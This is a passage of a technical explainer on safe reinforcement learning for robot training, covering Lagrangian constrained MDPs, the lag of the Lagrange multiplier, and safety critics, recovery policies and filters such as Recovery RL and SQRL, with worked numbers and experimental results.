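# Combining Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning with recovery policies and safety filters during robot training

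## Why does a robot that learns under a Lagrangian constraint need a second safeguard?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives a description of the robot's situation (the state) and chooses an action. The robot carries out the action, and the designer's scoring rule returns a number, the reward, for progress on the task. Over many attempts, called episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

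Many robot controllers are trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Training on the robot itself often produces a better policy for the task. But learning requires failures, and on real hardware every failure has consequences, as *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out. A legged robot that falls can damage itself or its surroundings, or injure a bystander. For robot arms, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) lists excessive contact forces, damaged objects, departures from the permitted workspace and failures that require human intervention.

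The usual way to write safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), a framework that goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Beside the reward it has a second number, the cost, which the designer charges for undesired events: 1 for a fall, say, or the energy that a movement consumes. The designer also sets a cost budget $d$. The learner then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

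$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the ways an episode under policy $\pi$ might go. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within the budget. $J(\pi)$ denotes the first average and $J_c(\pi)$ the second.

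### Turning the budget into a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximize one number and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method folds the condition into the objective with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary problem again, with reward $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. Under mild conditions some price exists at which the penalized problem has the same optimum as the constrained one. Nobody knows that price in advance, so a Lagrangian learner searches for it while it trains:

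1. Run the current policy for one or more episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost $J_c$ from those records.
3. Improve the policy on the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$.
4. Move the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. Then return to the first step.

If measured cost exceeds the budget the price goes up, and if there is slack it comes down.

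Algorithms differ in which data they may use to improve the policy. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), use only data that the current policy generated. Off-policy algorithms also use stored data, which may come from earlier versions of the policy, human demonstrations or another controller. Shithil and Liu train their arm off-policy because the robot learns more from each hour of operation. But off-policy learning makes the cost harder to estimate. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, argue that the mismatch between stored data and the current policy adds bias and variance to the cost estimate, which makes the multiplier oscillate. Most Lagrangian learners have therefore stayed on-policy, and they need a great many interactions to converge.

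### An average permits individual failures

A policy that exactly meets a budget of 0.05 falls per episode satisfies the constraint but still falls about 50 times in 1,000 episodes. Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a fall at the start, so the numerical example below counts falls per episode without discounting.

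A limit on average cost is a soft constraint, while a hard constraint must hold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque as an example of a hard constraint, since exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. Daneshmand and colleagues make the same distinction for falls. They say that methods that trade cost against return suit settings where some failures are tolerable, but they prefer to make falls as rare as possible instead of allowing a set amount.

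Setting the budget to zero turns a soft constraint into a hard one on paper, but it works badly in training. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. However, the term $J_c - d$ can then never be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and one unlucky episode makes the learner permanently more cautious. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also assumes, when it sets up its Lagrangian, that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible with a zero budget. And the multiplier would still not rise until the robot had fallen.

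### The price rises only after the falls

That last problem remains under any budget. Take the budget of 0.05 falls per episode again and a beginner policy that falls in half its episodes. Let the step size be 0.1, let the multiplier start at zero and update it after every episode. On average each episode then adds

$$0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.05) = 0.045 .$$

Suppose the risky gait is faster and earns enough extra reward that the learner will give it up only once the penalty per fall, $\lambda$, reaches 2 units. That takes $2/0.045 \approx 44$ episodes, during which the robot falls about 22 times.

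The calculation holds the fall rate at one half throughout, which is pessimistic because a partial penalty should already improve the gait a little. But a lower fall rate does not reduce the number of falls needed to raise the multiplier from 0 to 2. Only a fall can raise the multiplier, and each one raises it by at most $0.1 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.095$, so at least 22 falls are needed. A robot that falls less often takes more episodes to get there, and each episode without a fall lowers the multiplier by 0.005.

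Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past excess cost. That makes it a pure integral controller, whose output is a running total of past error, and such controllers lag behind the disturbance they correct. One result is sharp cost spikes early in training. According to Cheng and colleagues, the multiplier also usually starts small, so the early penalty is weak and the policy can keep sampling actions with high reward and high cost.

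Belouadah and colleagues measured how long the lag lasts. They ran PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard algorithm, on nine simulated tasks, including running robots with a speed limit and vehicles that had to avoid marked zones. They used ordinary settings, with the multiplier starting at 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Once average cost exceeded the limit, the learner took 5 to 26 epochs of 20,000 time steps each, depending on the task, to bring it back under. For a robot that takes 50 control steps a second, this would mean between half an hour and almost three hours over the limit each time. These times are only indicative, because experiments on hardware use smaller batches of data.

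A larger step size or a higher initial multiplier shortens the lag but can make the learner too cautious. With a step size of 1 in the example above, three falls would push the multiplier past 2, even if they were bad luck in an otherwise good gait. The learner might then settle on standing still to avoid falling. Belouadah and colleagues found that large initial multipliers in their baseline often led to overly conservative policies, while small ones could prolong violations or make the cost oscillate.

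Several recent methods improve the update. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts as soon as estimated cost exceeds the limit, without waiting for the multiplier, which cuts recovery time to between 2 and 8 epochs. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbance and report up to 74 percent fewer violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neural network that supplies a separate multiplier for every state, with a quadratic penalty to compensate for delayed updates. However, all of these methods still learn the multiplier from cost that has already occurred. Zhang and colleagues' method even allows some early violation by design. It starts with a temporary budget equal to the current cost and tightens it gradually, because forcing the cost down at once causes overshoot.

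Constrained policy optimization, a 2017 method, takes another route and checks the predicted cost before it accepts each policy update. Kushwaha and colleagues give its guarantee, which is that the new policy's average cost exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far one update may move the policy and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected extra cost, over all states, of acting by the new policy instead of the old one. With the common settings $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The method tends to do much better than its bound, but the bound is no basis for leaving a robot unattended, and it again concerns an average.

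Kushwaha and colleagues say that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee strict constraint satisfaction until it has converged. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter and adds that physical systems often still need safeguards during both training and deployment.

### What a safeguard does

A safeguard is any mechanism that replaces or corrects the learner's action before the robot executes it, or that takes control away from the learner. The task policy is the policy that is learning the job, and the action it proposes may differ from the one the robot executes. A safeguard changes what the robot does now, which the multiplier cannot do because it only affects what the task policy tends to do after future updates.

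To intervene in time, a safeguard needs some forecast of trouble. Often this comes from a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to a later violation. Shithil and Liu train theirs on the rule

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

with $c_t = 1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the action causes a violation at once, its risk is 1 and the calculation stops there. If not, its risk is that of the next step, slightly discounted. In this way the warning spreads backward from recorded failures to the actions that came before them. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ sets how far ahead the critic warns. At 0.9, an action that makes a violation certain five steps later scores 0.59, and one that makes it certain twenty steps later scores only 0.12.

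A recovery policy, one of the three main kinds of safeguard, is a separate controller that steers the robot back to safer states, usually over many steps, and then returns control. The 2021 method Recovery RL pairs one with a safety critic. Shithil and Liu train their recovery policy before the robot starts learning, on recordings of a human operator backing the arm out of near-failures, because practicing recovery on the robot would mean exploring the states where exploration does damage.

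At each step, a safety filter checks the proposed action and, if it would take the robot out of a safe set, substitutes a permitted one, typically the nearest. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is non-negative inside the safe set, and permit only actions that keep its value from falling faster than a limited rate. The filter needs a way to predict an action's effect, such as a model of the robot's dynamics.

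A reset controller returns the robot to a starting state, for instance by standing it up after a fall. If it acts only after a violation, a human does not have to pick the robot up, but the fall still happens. It can also act before a violation. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Eysenbach and others that learns a reset policy alongside the task policy and aborts an attempt when it predicts that the robot could not get back from the state it is heading toward.

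Safeguards can be triggered by the robot's state alone or by the action it proposes in that state. Daneshmand and colleagues use a state trigger. They define a region around the upright standing pose, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves it, regardless of the task policy's next action. This rule needs no forecast for each action, but the region has to be small enough that recovery is still possible at its edge, so the recovery policy takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen. Shithil and Liu use an action trigger. They replace an action when its estimated risk reaches a threshold, or when the critic has too little evidence to estimate the risk well. From the same position above a USB socket, the safeguard may allow a gentle push but replace a hard one. This interrupts the learner less, provided that the critic estimates risk correctly.

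Both critics and recovery policies can fail. Shithil and Liu state that their system cannot guarantee zero violations because it learns both the critic and the recovery policy from finite data. Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of recovery takeovers still ended in a fall for one of their simulated robots, the four-legged "Ant". Barrier filters have a firmer mathematical basis, but Bista notes that an inaccurate dynamics model weakens their guarantee and that sometimes no available action satisfies the barrier.

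### Which part handles what

Hybrid schemes aim to use the multiplier for costs that a designer is willing to trade against reward, such as energy, wear or mild contact, and the safeguard for events that must not happen, such as collisions or excessive force. An average is the right measure for the tradable costs, and a few high-cost episodes early in training do no lasting harm.

Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. One candidate action, flying to a crowded area at high power, has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a delay-cost advantage of 1.4, meaning that it brings both more reward and more delay than average. At a multiplier of 4, its net score is $5.2 - 4 \times 1.4 = -0.4$, so the learner would avoid it even without a filter. Early in training, however, the multiplier might be only 1, and the score would then be 3.8, the highest of the three available actions.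 The filter blocks the action at either multiplier because the action fails the barrier check.

Some events, such as falls, can be handled by either the multiplier or the second safeguard. Kushwaha and colleagues treat a fall as a 0/1 cost and cap its probability, so the multiplier handles it, while Daneshmand and colleagues use a recovery policy. The choice depends mostly on the robot. The 22 falls in the example above are perhaps acceptable for a small robot on a padded floor, but not for a heavy humanoid working near people.

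## How does Recovery RL work, and what did it show?

In Recovery RL, the task policy maximizes reward alone, with no Lagrange multiplier, and a learned recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) compared this design with several Lagrangian methods but did not combine the two. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a recovery policy works better than a multiplier, but much weaker evidence about what a multiplier would add to a recovery policy.

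Earlier safety methods from control theory assumed at least an approximate model of the robot's dynamics. A navigation system by Richter and Roy learned to predict collisions but responded with a hand-designed controller. The 2018 reset policy by Eysenbach and others had to be able to return the robot to its starting state, which Thananjeyan and colleagues consider impractical for many tasks. Recovery RL uses data to learn both how to predict danger and how to respond to it, and it returns the robot only to a nearby state that it estimates to be safe.

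In their first preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to get through a tight passage to explain why they use two policies. A single policy that weighs reward against a collision penalty has conflicting incentives to enter the passage and to avoid it. With two policies, the task policy can keep trying to get through, and the recovery policy overrides only the moves that are likely to end in a collision.

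Formally, the problem is a constrained MDP with a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_0,a_0)\le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} .$$

$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}$ is the discounted probability of a violation later in the episode, and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is the level of risk the designer tolerates. An episode ends at its first violation, as it often would on a real robot that has to stop for repairs. A Lagrangian learner would adjust a penalty weight to bring the average risk down to $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Recovery RL instead applies the limit to every action the task policy proposes.

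### Training the safety critic

Recovery RL's safety critic comes from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) and follows the risk equation that the previous section gave for Shithil and Liu's later system. The critic is a neural network, $\hat Q_{\text{risk}}$, that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. For every recorded step, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side of that equation as a target $y_t$, using the network's own estimate of the next step's risk. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12\big(\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2$.

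Suppose a recording shows a robot driving into a wall, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.5. The target for the moment of contact is 1, regardless of the network's current output. Once the network has learned this value, the target becomes 0.5 for the step before contact, and then 0.25 for the step before that. In this way, a few recorded collisions can teach the network that the area around the wall is dangerous.

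Since the target contains the network's own estimate, errors can reinforce themselves. Thananjeyan and colleagues take two standard precautions. They compute the targets with a slowly changing copy of the network, and they train two critics and use the higher risk estimate.

The estimate for the next step assumes that the robot continues under the mixed policy, in which the recovery policy can take over from the task policy. The critic therefore estimates the risk of taking an action now and then continuing with the recovery policy available. An action that would lead to a collision under the task policy alone can still get a low risk estimate if the recovery policy can prevent the collision. As the recovery policy improves, the task policy can therefore have more actions to choose from.

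The critic cannot learn to predict violations without examples, so training begins with offline data collected before the task policy starts acting. These data must contain violations but need not show the task being done. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. For the grasping tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper toward a block, with random noise added near the block to make it likely to topple. They then trained the critic on these data for 10,000 updates. The violations are real, but a person can keep them mild, for example by gently tipping over a glass that an untrained robot might knock off the table, as the preprint suggests.

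### One time step, from proposal to update

At every step the algorithm compares the critic's score for the proposed action with the threshold:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An action triggers this takeover. Thananjeyan and colleagues also describe a simpler variant in which the critic scores only the state, but it can't respond until the robot has reached an unsafe state.

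The threshold is hard to interpret without the discount factor. In a simulated maze, Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.15$. An action that makes a collision certain $k$ steps later scores $0.5^k$, so the recovery policy takes over only if the collision is at most two steps away. On the physical robot, they used 0.55 and 0.05, and the same calculation gives five steps.

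Uncertain dangers can also pass the check. In one version of a task where a gripper must lift out a block without toppling others, the discount factor was 0.85 and the risk threshold was 0.35. An action with a 41 percent chance of toppling a block at the next step, and no later risk, then scores $0.85\times0.41\approx0.349$, so the robot executes it. The threshold is a tuning parameter, and a designer cannot read it as an accident rate. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares several ways of training a critic on a simple control problem and reports that critics like this one identify most safe states correctly, but only with a well-chosen threshold.

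The following trace uses the maze settings with invented scores. The reward is the negative distance to the goal, which lies to the right, behind a wall.

1. The task policy proposes a move to the right, straight toward the goal.
2. The critic scores this move at 0.25, which is above 0.15, so the algorithm rejects it.
3. The recovery policy chooses a move to the left. The robot executes it without a further check, since the method has no fallback behind the recovery policy.
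4. The robot ends up slightly farther from the goal. It receives a reward of −6.1 and a cost of 0.
5. The algorithm stores the step in two separate buffers. The task buffer receives the state, the *proposed* move to the right, the new state and the reward. The recovery buffer receives the state, the *executed* move to the left, the new state and the cost.
6. The task policy trains on a batch from the task buffer. The critic trains on a batch from the recovery buffer, which also holds the offline data.

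The entry in the task buffer deliberately pairs the proposed move to the right with the result of the executed move to the left. This is called relabelling. When the task policy proposes driving into the wall, the result is that the robot goes back to the left, and the entry records this. If the buffer held the executed action instead, the task policy would learn what happens when the robot moves left but not what happens when it proposes moving right, and it might keep proposing that move.

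The critic's buffer, by contrast, must record the actions the robot actually took, because the critic has to learn which physical movements lead to collisions.

On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe how this works in the maze. Early in training, the task policy steers the robot straight toward the goal, the recovery policy pulls it back from the wall, and the robot bounces back and forth. Later, the robot reaches the goal but still needs the recovery policy to step in occasionally. By the end, it gets through the maze with few interventions.

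### Two kinds of recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways, and the choice affected the experimental results. The model-free version is a neural network that returns one action for each state. Training adjusts the network to lower the critic's score for that action and does not reward exploration.

The model-based version also learns to predict how the robot moves. At each step, a planner simulates many short action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest total risk,

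$$\sum_{i=0}^{H}\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i}),$$

where $\hat s_{t+i}$ is the predicted state and $H$, the planning horizon, was between 5 and 15 steps. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again at the next step if the task policy's new proposal is still too risky. For tasks with camera images, the model predicts a compressed representation of the image instead of the image itself.

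### The environment that the task policy experiences

From the task policy's side, the safeguard is part of the environment. If $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, the task policy learns under altered dynamics:

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if the algorithm accepts } a,\\[2pt] P(s'\mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{if it rejects } a.\end{cases}$$

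The task policy can thus use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose soft actor-critic, a common off-policy method.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call such a problem a filtered MDP and define it more completely. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the robot executes when the task policy proposes $a$, both the dynamics and the reward depend on $\phi(s,a)$:

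$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big).$$

The change to the reward matters if, for example, the reward depends on the energy a movement uses. The task policy's reward then reflects the energy used by the recovery action, not by the action the task policy proposed. Recovery RL handles this correctly in practice because it stores the reward the robot received, although its equation covers only the dynamics.

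Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter that never changes. In Recovery RL, the critic and the recovery policy keep learning, so the algorithm may later accept an action it once rejected. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the altered dynamics can change even within an episode, and offer only an informal theoretical discussion. If the safeguard stayed fixed after pretraining, the task policy would face an ordinary MDP and the usual theory would apply.

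### Six simulated tasks

In four of the six simulated tasks, a point-like robot moves in two dimensions. Navigation 1 and Navigation 2 contain obstacles, Maze contains walls, and Image Maze is a shorter maze in which the robot has only camera images. In the fifth task, Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any block, and tilting one by 15 degrees counts as a violation. The sixth is a harder version with a second arm that sweeps through the workspace. The supplement lists the size of each offline dataset, including the one for the physical robot.

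| Task | Offline steps | Steps with a violation | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

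Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with a learner that ignored violations and with five safe methods:

- Lagrangian relaxation (LR) adds the critic's risk estimate to the training objective, weighted by a multiplier that rises when estimated risk exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$.
- Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) subtracts the weighted risk estimate from the reward and updates the multiplier in the same way.
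- Risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO) uses the LR objective but lowers the weight to zero on a fixed schedule.
- SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, combines LR with a filter that rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high.
- The reward penalty method deducts a fixed amount for each violation and uses no critic.

The multipliers in LR, RCPO and SQRL, unlike the basic multiplier of the previous section, respond to risk estimated by a critic that had already learned from hundreds of offline violations, so they can adjust without new accidents. They also started high, with tuned starting values for LR ranging from 10 to 5,000, compared with 0.001 for Belouadah and colleagues' baseline. A slow rise from near zero therefore cannot explain why these methods did worse than Recovery RL.

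The main measure was the ratio

$$\frac{\text{task successes so far}+1}{\text{violations so far}+1},$$

averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. Both kinds of recovery policy did well in the four navigation tasks. In the two grasping tasks only the model-based version clearly beat the other methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes the recovery policy more robust to errors in the critic.

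The ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 299 successes and 29 violations, despite 20 more violations. A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 50 successes and 50 violations. The ratio is also very sensitive when violations are rare. After 100 successes, the first violation cuts it from 101 to 50.5, so a difference of a few violations can produce a large advantage.

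The supplement's separate plots of successes and violations support the main result. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every task, and any safer method succeeded less often. Many other methods completed about as many tasks but with far more violations. The exception is Object Extraction with the moving obstacle, where Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The first preprint reported a range of 2 to 80 times, from three seeds per method. The published range is 2 to 20 times, from ten seeds and some changed settings, although the project page still shows the old figures. The tuning may also have favored Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues first chose $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ for their own method and then used the same values for the others. This gave all methods the same kind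 of critic, but a Lagrangian learner might have done better with a different threshold.

The researchers tuned the penalty weights of the other methods extensively. On Object Extraction, the results of LR, RCPO and the reward penalty depended strongly on that weight, whereas Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds. This is an advantage on a real robot, where each extra tuning run can cause damage.

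### The da Vinci experiments

The physical experiments used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose arms are expensive, delicate and driven by cables that make their movements imprecise. The robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target, from one of two starting positions, without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only small images from an overhead camera. A separate neural network detected collisions from the motor currents and joint positions, so the violation counts depend on its reliability.

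In the hardware test, Recovery RL with the model-free recovery policy had a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method. It generally had both more successes and fewer violations. However, the test compared it only with the unconstrained learner and LR, with three runs of each method. The unconstrained learner never made progress from the harder starting position, so LR was the only serious competitor. The test did not include SQRL, which has both a multiplier and a filter.

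On a second task, the robot had to reach a target without entering an invisible forbidden zone. Recovery RL again did better than LR and the unconstrained learner. The first preprint had reported a twelvefold advantage on this task, but the zone exists only in software, so a violation involves no collision. The later threefold figure comes from the task with real obstacles and is more relevant to physical safety.

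### Which components mattered

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the simulated Object Extraction task to find out which were necessary.

Without offline pretraining, performance was much worse. The critic then had to learn about toppled blocks from the task policy's own accidents, a problem the multiplier shares. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. A safeguard can therefore work as intended and still ruin the learning if the data do not match the actions the task policy proposed.

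Stopping all updates to the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. This is encouraging for robots because a fixed safeguard is easier to test in advance and gives the task policy a stable environment. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the recovery policy fixed while a robot arm's task policy learns, because there are too few new failures to train the recovery policy on.

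Recovery RL also performed well with 1,000 offline steps instead of 20,000, and its performance declined markedly only with smaller datasets. If violations were as frequent in those 1,000 steps as in the full dataset, only about 18 of the steps included a toppled block. However, this was a single simulated task with precise state information, and a robot that has to recognize danger in camera images may well need more examples.

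### Why violations still happened

A violation can occur because the critic gives no warning or because the recovery policy fails to avert the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues separate the two in the supplement by reporting how often the recovery policy was in control when a violation occurred. In Object Extraction, it was in control during 95 percent of violations with the model-free version and 98 percent with the model-based version. In the maze, the figures were 83 and 86 percent. The critic had recognized the danger in these cases, but possibly too late, since a late warning also counts as a failure of the recovery policy. They suggest that such a system could call a human supervisor when recovery is difficult to learn.

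With the moving obstacle, the shares were only 55 and 27 percent, so the critic missed many of the dangers. The critic was also the weak point on the da Vinci robot, the one setting where collisions could damage a real machine. The share there was zero, meaning the recovery policy was not in control at any of the recorded collisions, so a human supervisor would not have been called either.

Later hardware systems have built on the design, and several changed how it predicts danger. Li and colleagues replaced the critic with a learned model that simulates the next few steps. Shithil and Liu kept the critic but added their evidence check, because they consider predicted risk alone unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *SRL-VIC* (2024) adapts Recovery RL to tasks where the robot must touch things, and its critic uses force and torque measurements.

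Recovery RL has no formal guarantees, which Thananjeyan and colleagues leave to future work. They say the method would have theoretical properties similar to those of earlier control methods if the dynamics were known and a suitable safe set were available, but it is meant for robots for which neither condition holds.

The offline data are another limitation. The comparison counts only violations during online training, not those that people deliberately caused beforehand. On the da Vinci robot, the 649 offline steps with a violation were acceptable because a person could control the contacts. For a legged robot, a comparable dataset would require many deliberate falls. *SRL-VIC* avoids this by collecting its offline data in simulation, where violations are harmless, but the critic's accuracy is then limited by the simulator's.

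*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan's 2022 dissertation, adds that methods of this kind need offline data from the same environment where the robot will later learn. However, a falling battery voltage or a worn actuator can change which actions are safe. The dissertation presents a follow-up method, MESA, which trains the critic on data from several environments with different dynamics so that the critic can adapt to a new one from a small dataset. In simulation, MESA cut violations in the new environment by about half compared with earlier methods.

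## How can a Lagrangian learner and a safeguard share one training loop?

Recovery RL trains its task policy on reward alone. A hybrid system also penalizes the task policy for cost, so the safeguard has to fit into a Lagrangian learner's training loop. For an off-policy learner, the loop looks like this:

```
for each time step:
    propose   a_task from the task policy in state s
    check     whether s and a_task trigger the safeguard
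    execute   a_exec: the safeguard's action if so, a_task if not
    store     s, a_task, a_exec, the new state, reward r, cost c
    update    reward critic Q_r and cost critic Q_c on stored steps
    update    task policy to increase Q_r - λ Q_c
every N time steps:
    update    λ = max(0, λ + α (cost estimate - budget d))
```

The two critics are neural networks that estimate the future reward and future cost after an action. If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the cost critic is a safety critic.

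Every design has to specify when the safeguard acts. Many compare a critic's risk estimate for the proposed action with a threshold. Others calculate a safety margin from a model of the robot, and some need no trigger because they adjust every action, if only slightly.

The designer must also choose whether to update the multiplier using the violations that still happen with the safeguard in place or the risk that the critic predicts for the proposed actions. If a robot arm's policy proposes ten hard pushes and the safeguard stops them all, the measured cost is zero but the predicted risk is high. The multiplier would then fall if it is updated using violations and rise if it is updated using predicted risk.

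The trigger and the policy update can use the same cost critic or separate ones. Sharing a critic saves data, but both parts then inherit its errors. If the critic rates a dangerous push as harmless, the safeguard doesn't block it and the penalty doesn't discourage it. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an imperfect cost critic weakens the safety guarantee. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* instead uses a critic that estimates how close a car would come to the edge of the road if it drove as safely as possible from now on. That value does not depend on the task policy, so the method needs no multiplier.

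### Masking risky actions and penalizing them

*Learning to be Safe* presents SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), an early design with both a Lagrangian learner and a safeguard. The robot first pretrains on an easier task where failures do little harm, for instance in simulation, then fine-tunes on the target task, where failures matter.

Pretraining produces both a first task policy and the safety critic. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so its data contain many safe actions followed by unsafe ones, and a critic trained on all of them would rate the safe actions as dangerous too. SQRL therefore trains the critic on a small set of recent episodes in which the critic was already blocking risky actions. During pretraining, SQRL also favors actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because these provide the clearest information about where the boundary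 lies.

The safeguard is a mask over the task policy's actions. It assigns zero probability to every action whose estimated risk exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The algorithm can't check every possible action, so it works with a sample:

1. Draw several candidate actions from the task policy.
2. Discard those whose estimated risk is above the threshold.
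3. Choose one of the rest at random, favoring those that the task policy makes more likely.
4. If none are left, execute the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

Srinivasan and colleagues report that the fallback in step 4 typically stabilizes the robot but limits the reward it can earn in the rest of the episode. SQRL has no separate recovery policy, so the fallback can only choose among the task policy's candidate actions and cannot prevent a fall if all of them lead to one.

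The mask also has a short horizon. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, even if an action makes a fall certain, the mask blocks it only when the fall is at most six steps away.

The Lagrangian part comes in during fine-tuning. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the task policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s,a)+\lambda\big(\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}-\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

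The multiplier rises when the average estimated risk of the task policy's unmasked actions exceeds the threshold, so the mask and the multiplier use the same critic and the same limit. As the multiplier shifts the task policy toward actions that pass the check, it should also become rarer for every candidate in step 2 to fail.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot had to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route. During fine-tuning, it fell into the lava only about 1 percent of the time. In a separate test with noisy movements, it took the long route at a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge at 0.2, so the threshold controlled how much risk it took.

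In the second task, a model of the four-legged robot Minitaur had practiced walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. With SQRL, the robot fell about 5 percent of the time. It fell about three times as often with ordinary soft actor-critic, which has no safety critic. In the third task, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than it had in pretraining. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but soft actor-critic performed the task better.

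These failure rates exclude pretraining, which took 500,000 steps for Minitaur. Soft actor-critic has neither the mask nor the multiplier, so the comparison with it does not show how much each one contributed.

The paper proves that every policy during fine-tuning stays below the risk threshold, provided that the critic is exact, the pretraining data cover every state and action that the robot later meets, and a safe action is always available. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The implementation departs from the theory by training the critic as if future actions came from the unmasked policy, because the early critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions.

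### Starting without a pretrained critic

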